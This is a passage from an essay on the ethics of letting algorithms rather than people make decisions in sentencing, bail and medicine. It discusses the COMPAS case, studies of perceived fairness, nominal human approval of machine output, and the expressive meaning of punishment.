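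None of this requires a person to decide every case. A parliament could vote to adopt a sentencing program, publish its results, make a minister answer for it and withdraw it if it worked badly. Citizens would then have some control over the program, as they do over tax rules.

But an official can answer for a program only if she can find out what it does. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that the court had used a risk score from a program called COMPAS when sentencing him. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because the company that made the program kept its formula secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court upheld his sentence, though it warned judges not to let such scores determine a sentence. A government could avoid the secrecy by building its own program, but if that program were a learned model, even its developers might not be able to explain a particular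 score.

Answerability can't always require reasons, however. Juries usually give none, and many people still accept their verdicts. They may do so because jurors are ordinary citizens, which suggests that citizens' participation can sometimes take the place of an explanation.

Tasioulas and Susienka both cite a 2021 poll in which 51% of Europeans wanted to replace at least some members of parliament with AI. Susienka suspects that the result reflects mistrust between people, and thinks we should ask how we reached this point. The result also raises a problem for anyone who defends human officials on democratic grounds, because citizens could vote for the machines. Their vote would give the machines some authority, but only while citizens could still vote to remove them.

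### Whether people find human decisions fairer

Psychologists have tested whether people think a decision is less fair when a machine makes it. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee had people read about decisions at work. Some read that a manager had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had made the same one. People thought the algorithm's decisions were as fair as the manager's for scheduling or assigning work, but less fair for hiring people or evaluating their work.

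Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia ran similar experiments about courts in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). People rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. The gap was smaller when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and made decisions that people could interpret. The gap seemed to arise mainly because people believed the human judge would be more accurate and more thorough, and less because they doubted that a machine could understand the parties' point of view.

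This last finding weakens the fairness gap as evidence that people value human decisions for their own sake. People who prefer a human judge because they expect her to be more accurate are not assuming that the machine decides as well. Yohanan Bigman and Kurt Gray came closer to testing what people prefer under that assumption. In 2018 they reported that people dislike machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the decision turns out well. But one good outcome doesn't show that a machine is reliable, so some participants may have thought it got lucky. A better experiment would persuade people that the human and the machine are equally accurate, check that they believe it, and then ask which is fairer.

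These studies all predate ChatGPT, and people who have since got used to asking a machine for advice may answer differently.

Perceived fairness is also a poor guide to what people deserve. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students give their opinion about a target only after the experimenters had set it. Although their opinions changed nothing, these students rated the procedure fairer than students who got no say did. A court could probably make its AI judge seem fairer in the same way, by holding a hearing that had no effect on the sentence. This would deceive defendants, even if it left them satisfied. Officials still have reason to care whether courts seem fair, because people may be less willing to obey courts they think unfair.

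### When a person only approves the result

An obvious compromise is to let the machine propose a decision and have a person approve it. But if the person merely signs, as Beth's judge did, hardly any of the goods discussed so far remain. Susienka cites a warning by the legal scholar Karen Yeung that such people may become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a system they only partly control as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Susienka doubts that they would often overrule the machine. She also says that COMPAS was never meant to be used on its own, but in practice it often has been.

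However, how often someone overrules the machine is a poor test of whether she is deciding. A doctor might agree with a hundred good recommendations in a row because she has thought about each patient and found nothing wrong. A colleague might approve the same hundred without reading them. If the machine had recommended something terrible for one of those patients, the first doctor would probably have rejected it, while her colleague would have approved it. A hospital could test for this difference by occasionally slipping a bad recommendation into a training exercise. It could also have doctors write down their own view before they see the machine's, and give them enough time to do it.

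Giving a person real control reduces accuracy if the machine is more accurate than the person. Most of the bail judges in the earlier study did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. If the two are equally accurate, the loss is much smaller. An official can also supply some of these goods without changing the decision. She can listen to the person, work out whether she agrees, explain the result and stay available for questions. If she can't endorse the decision, she needs the power to send it back.

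### People harmed by worse decisions

Insisting on a human decision may be unfair if the machine is better. In an invented example, human judges wrongly jail 50 of every 1,000 defendants and a machine wrongly jails 30. With human judges, all 1,000 defendants may get the respect that Susienka describes, but 20 more of them are wrongly jailed. Those 20 could reasonably say that they would rather have been free than respected. They might add that jailing innocent people is a poor way to respect them.

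Susienka concedes that machines may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. She doesn't want to stop people from choosing one. This suggests treating a human decision as something people can claim or give up.

Letting people choose between a human and a machine works well in medicine, where the patient takes most of the risk, but less well for bail. Many defendants would pick whichever they expected to be more lenient, and other people could suffer if it released someone dangerous. A legislature would therefore have to decide for everyone how much accuracy to give up to have a human decide. Experiments can't determine how many wrongful detentions a human decision is worth, and a legislature could reasonably conclude that it isn't worth any.

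A court or hospital can often avoid the trade-off by dividing the work. A machine could estimate how likely a defendant is to miss his court date, and a judge could decide whether that risk justifies keeping him from his children for three months.

### Scans, treatments and sentences

These arguments hardly apply to reading a scan. Later tests can often show whether the reading was right, and the patient may care only about its accuracy, as Tasioulas says of cancer diagnosis. She may still care very much who tells her the result.

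The choice of treatment also depends on what she wants from her life, so the decision that matters most is her own, and neither her doctor nor a program can commit to an option for her. She may still want a doctor who knows her to help her think and to share some of the burden of deciding.

If the patient is unconscious, someone else has to decide. Karlan imagines a doctor called Dahlia who uses a program to predict what such a patient would want. The program predicts that she would accept aggressive treatment, and the operation succeeds, but the patient wakes up and says that she would have refused it. Karlan thinks it is reasonable for Dahlia to feel regret even though she did the best she could. A more accurate program would make such mistakes rarer, but it would not give the patient someone who is sorry for what happened to her.

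The case for a human decision is strongest in criminal sentencing. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1965 that punishment expresses a community's condemnation, and that this distinguishes it from a penalty such as a parking ticket. Someone who gets an automated parking fine loses money, and can complain if the machine misread her number plate, but someone who goes to prison also learns that her fellow citizens blame her for what she did. If no citizen has considered her case, it is unclear whether anyone has blamed her, even if her sentence was the right length.
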